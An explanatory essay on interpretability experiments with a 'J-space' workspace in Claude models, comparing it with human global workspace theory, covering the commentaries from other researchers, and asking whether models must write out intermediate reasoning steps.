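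Dehaene and Naccache developed a version of the theory with the biologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which the workspace is a network of neurons with long connections across the brain. They describe two signs that it exists. The first is ignition. About a quarter of a second after an image or sound, the brain's response either dies away or suddenly spreads and sustains itself. The second is limited capacity, which explains why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice somebody in a gorilla costume.

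Workspace theory may explain why people calculate slowly. Sackur and Dehaene concluded from their chaining experiments that a result must enter the workspace before another process can use it. If the workspace takes one result at a time, a long calculation has to be a slow sequence of steps. A network without a workspace might then have only the equivalent of fast, unconscious processing. But if a workspace operates within a network's forward pass, the comparison between that pass and fast thought is doubtful.

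### The J-space

The Jacobian lens identifies internal patterns that each correspond to one token in the model's vocabulary. Typically only about 25 are active at once. The J-space is the part of the internal state that a small number of these patterns can account for. The neurons that carry it also carry other information, and it never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in the internal state. Bengio had proposed building a narrow channel like this into networks, but in Claude it emerged during training without anyone designing it.

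The J-space can hold content unrelated to what the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at higher layers, "seven" as the model copied, although the output contained only the sentence. This resembles a person doing mental arithmetic while their hands are busy. The model's control over the J-space was also imperfect. When it was told to ignore a topic, the topic still appeared there more often than when nobody had mentioned it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

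### Changing an unspoken fact

If the J-space holds intermediate results, changing one should change the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude did change its answer, giving the number of legs as 6. They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the unspoken fact with another from the same category. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

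Swapping the unspoken fact took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the fact before it has worked out the answer. If the pattern for "spider" already included part of the pattern for "8", and the swap therefore changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The researchers also measured the unspoken facts without the lens, by averaging the model's internal states over prompts that implied the same fact in different ways. Only 10 to 15 percent of the variation in the resulting patterns was in the J-space. Yet swapping just that part changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28 percent. When the researchers kept the remainder from influencing the J-space, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6 percent.

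Claude can also use the same pattern to answer different questions. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. However, only 76 of 192 such swaps worked across countries, months, animals and number words, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Most failures occurred when the lens had barely detected the original item.

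### Automatic and flexible processing

A model can use the same information with or without the J-space, depending on the task. To continue a text with lines of equal width, it has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude such texts with three different tasks. In each case they replaced any count in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding count in the sixties. These are the results for one text:

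| Task | Did counts appear in the J-space? | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | No | None; the line still broke in the same place |
| Give the number of characters | Yes | Answer changed from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes, at more positions | Answer changed from F to S |

Across 11 texts, Claude performed all three tasks correctly nearly every time, so it had the count in each task. But the count entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or use it further. In *No Space Like J-Space*, thezvi compares this division to System 1 and System 2.

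The comparison is reasonable but loose. Psychologists can occupy a person's working memory and see which tasks the person then does worse, but researchers have no established way to tell which tasks are automatic for a model. Gurnee and colleagues can't reliably predict which tasks will use the J-space. They suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't use it, but then the claim that automatic tasks don't use the J-space would be true by definition.

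### Removing the J-space

To see which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers deleted the ten most active patterns at every position in the text, across a small, medium or large range of layers. They kept the patterns for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output next, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning but not its ability to produce words.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent. Even with the most extensive removal, it did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy on two-hop questions fell from almost perfect to almost zero. It also did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5, left intact, at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets.

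On tests of simple recall, Claude could still pick the right fact from several choices, but it did much worse on trivia questions where it had to produce the answer itself. Many trivia questions need only one step, so the J-space seems to matter for more than chaining steps together.

On grade-school word problems, removing the J-space lowered Claude's score much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the text held the intermediate results instead, as paper does for a person. However, part of the difference may come from the removal procedure. It leaves the model's most likely next tokens in place, and these would usually include an intermediate result that the model is about to write. Intermediate results aren't protected in this way when the model answers at once.

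### How closely does the J-space resemble a human workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache see many parallels between people and Claude. In both, a small share of the available information can be reported, reaches many processes and supports deliberate reasoning, while routine processing goes on without it. They also suggest that Anthropic run some of the tests that psychologists use on people.

In one of these tests, a sentence mentions croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower, and Claude has to name a country that the sentence does not describe. Removing the pattern for "France" from the lower layers of the workspace made Claude wrongly answer "France" about five times as often. Claude could still name France almost as well as before when asked which country the sentence described. People also seem to need deliberate control to hold back a tempting answer, such as "10 cents" in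 the bat-and-ball problem.

Another test resembles trace conditioning, in which people link two events across a gap. Claude saw lists in which the first word determined the last, so a list beginning with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words came between it and the first, but not when the two words were adjacent.

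Dehaene and Naccache also describe several differences, three of which matter for multi-step reasoning:

| | Human workspace | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Loops between brain areas keep a thought active | Information passes once up through the layers |
| Capacity | Three or four items | About 25 patterns, but perhaps six separate ideas |
| Entry | All or nothing | Apparently close to all or nothing, on later evidence |

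They consider the lack of loops a key difference, though successive layers and successive tokens partly make up for it. Gurnee and colleagues add that a network without loops can do whatever a looping one does, as long as it has at least as many layers as the other has loops. It can even do more, because each layer can carry out a different operation.

The capacity estimate fell because many of the 25 patterns concern the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at once, with only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole family of animal words appeared after the first few items, including animals not yet listed. The model apparently represented the category rather than remembering dozens of separate words.

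Dehaene and Naccache at first objected that nobody had shown all-or-nothing entry, or ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude sentences in which they replaced the vector for a country's name with a mixture of the vectors for two countries' names. In the lower layers, the internal state reflected the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way up, it switched sharply to one country or the other, even when the mixture was balanced. This looks like ignition, although Dehaene and Naccache still say it has not been fully demonstrated.

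A memory load makes calculation harder for people, and Claude also has trouble doing two things at once. When it had to think about citrus fruits while working out 3² − 2 and copying a sentence, the answer to the calculation reached the top of the lens in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when it had only the calculation to think about. The fruit and the answer rarely appeared at the same token, whereas two topics that needed no calculation shared tokens about as often as expected by chance. Claude could spread the two tasks over different tokens of the sentence it was copying, but it could not do this if it had to answer immediately.

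### Where other commentators disagree

Anthropic published Dehaene and Naccache's comments with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the other two is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They accept that some of Claude's internal representations are especially available for report and reasoning. But they want more evidence that these representations belong to a single system with shared limits, since each might reach the rest of the network by its own route. They also point out that Anthropic has not found the separate specialised processors that a workspace is supposed to connect.

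The human bottleneck comes from many processes competing for a single workspace. If the representations in Claude reach other circuits independently, there is less reason to expect the model to handle them one at a time. The interference between the citrus-fruit and arithmetic tasks suggests some competition, but this evidence comes from only one pair of tasks.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of language models, wrote the other commentary. Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results within a forward pass, and had expected this. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 in the natural way, a model has to represent 7 somewhere between its layers. Nanda takes no strong view on whether this working memory resembles a global workspace.

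Nanda's team tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with mixed success. On two-hop questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken fact. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, which the model may represent in similar ways. The arithmetic experiment failed, perhaps because the replication had mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. The lens evidence for arithmetic in successive stages therefore comes mainly from Claude, though Lin and colleagues used a different method to show that a small GPT-2 network calculates one result after another.

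The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* is harsher, calling the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. It also warns that experiments on language models are very hard to control, and that simpler explanations sometimes fit better once researchers add the right controls. The complaint about consciousness doesn't affect the case for intermediate results, which depends only on whether changing them changes the answer. The warning about controls is more relevant. In Nanda's two-hop results, when swapping the answer works better than swapping the unspoken fact, it is hard to tell whether the model used the fact at all.

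### Is a forward pass like fast human thought?

A forward pass can include operations that people seem able to perform only slowly, as well as a great deal of automatic processing. Sackur and Dehaene's participants could not use an unseen result in a second operation, but Claude calculated 42 from 21 and then 49 from 42 before producing any tokens.

Even a small network can do far more in a few stages than a person can do in the corresponding time. The version of GPT-2 that Deng and colleagues trained to multiply nine-digit numbers has 12 layers, or 24 stages. At 5 milliseconds a stage, one forward pass corresponds to 0.12 seconds of human thought. The product has up to 18 digits, so if the network writes one digit per pass, the whole answer takes

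18 × 0.12 s ≈ 2.2 s

Hardly anyone could multiply two nine-digit numbers in that time. The product's digits appeared only in the network's answer, so the network had not worked out the product and written it down beforehand.

The time people need to solve a problem does not predict whether GPT-6 Astra can answer it without intermediate steps, though it should if a forward pass were like fast human thought. The model's time horizon is almost a hundred times longer on competition mathematics than on KenKen puzzles.

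Networks also seem to divide automatic from flexible processing differently than people do. Claude apparently did the first addition in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 outside the J-space. A calculation that takes a child deliberate effort may be automatic for a model trained on it often enough, as 3 × 10 is for an adult.

### Do people's limits apply to networks?

People calculate slowly for several reasons that have little to do with the problem. Their neurons are slow, they can keep only a few items in mind, and they seem to make decisions one at a time. A network doesn't share these limits to the same degree.

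Memory is the clearest example of how networks differ from people. Gurnee and colleagues note that human working memory fades within seconds, whereas attention lets a model retrieve any internal state from earlier in the text if a lower layer computed it. A person doing long multiplication has to remember partial totals while working out each product, but a network can compute and store many of the products at once. Much of the reason people need explicit steps therefore doesn't apply to networks.

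Networks also have difficulties that people don't. A person who knows two linked facts can recall one and then the other, but a model may retrieve the first fact too late in its layers to look up the second. Human thought is again a poor guide, but here it makes the task look easier for a network than it is.

People's habits could also influence models through the text used to train them. People usually show the steps when they explain a long calculation, so that text contains many worked solutions and fewer immediate answers to hard problems. This might make models better at calculating in writing than in a single pass, even when they have enough layers to do the calculation in one pass. The multiplication experiments fit this idea, because a change in training was enough to make networks much better at multiplying without written steps. If the weakness comes from training, it isn't evidence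 of a limit on what networks can do.

### What silent deliberation supports

Even if networks shared people's limits, the human evidence would not show that they have to write out intermediate steps. Adults who work out 17 × 24 in their heads need intermediate results but no written record of them, and the experiments on Claude show that a network can also form and use such results without writing them out.

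The J-space removal experiment suggests that written steps help models much as paper helps people. This would explain why a model does better with written steps on problems it can sometimes solve without them, but the improvement doesn't show that the steps are necessary.

Some problems, such as chains of additions and subtractions, can be solved without the intermediate results a person would use. So we can't determine what a network must do just by listing the steps people take.

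The human evidence is weaker still for causal inference, and it gives little reason to expect that causal inference in general requires written steps. People see some causes without deliberating, and nobody has established that they need deliberate steps to predict the result of an intervention. Networks such as CausalPFN can also estimate the effect of a treatment in a forward pass, if the data meet the assumptions behind the estimate.

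### The reply from fixed depth

A defender of written steps can argue from the network's fixed depth instead of from the comparison with fast thought. A standard transformer cannot finish a chain of operations in one forward pass if the chain is too long for its layers, however much it knows, and written steps remove that limit.

People and networks differ here in a way that favours the defender, because a network may need writing more than a person does for long chains. According to Gurnee and colleagues, loops in the brain can sustain a thought and develop it over any number of cycles without the person putting it into words. A standard transformer has to produce tokens to do the same. A patient person with a good memory could silently carry out a chain of fifty operations, while a network might have to write some of them down.

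In a short calculation, a network's successive layers can serve as the equivalent of a person's silent steps, but in a longer one, successive tokens have to serve as those steps.

Claude's bracketed sum gives a rough idea of how soon that can happen. The lens ranked 21 first about 71 percent of the way through the layers and 42 about eight percentage points later. The workspace seems to end at about 92 percent, after which the layers mostly prepare the output. At the same pace, the number of further operations that would fit after the first sum is

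(92 − 71) / 8 ≈ 2.6

The problem required two sequential operations, which used most of the available layers. This is only one problem, and a better-trained model might find the first sum earlier or use fewer layers for each operation. Nanda expects larger and more capable models to do more within a single pass, but also considers the number of sequential steps a major bottleneck, which makes it useful for models to write out intermediate results, especially on the hardest tasks.

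The reply is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument. If the standard conjecture about circuits is right, the reply applies to calculations whose steps a network cannot combine or carry out in parallel, such as tracking five cups through a long enough series of rearrangements. It doesn't apply to all exact calculation, since a circuit of constant depth can multiply integers of any length. The network also doesn't need to write readable text, because it could get the extra depth by running its layers again or feeding its internal state back in. The reply depends on the number of layers, not on how people think, so it would hold even if people could do all their arithmetic instantly.
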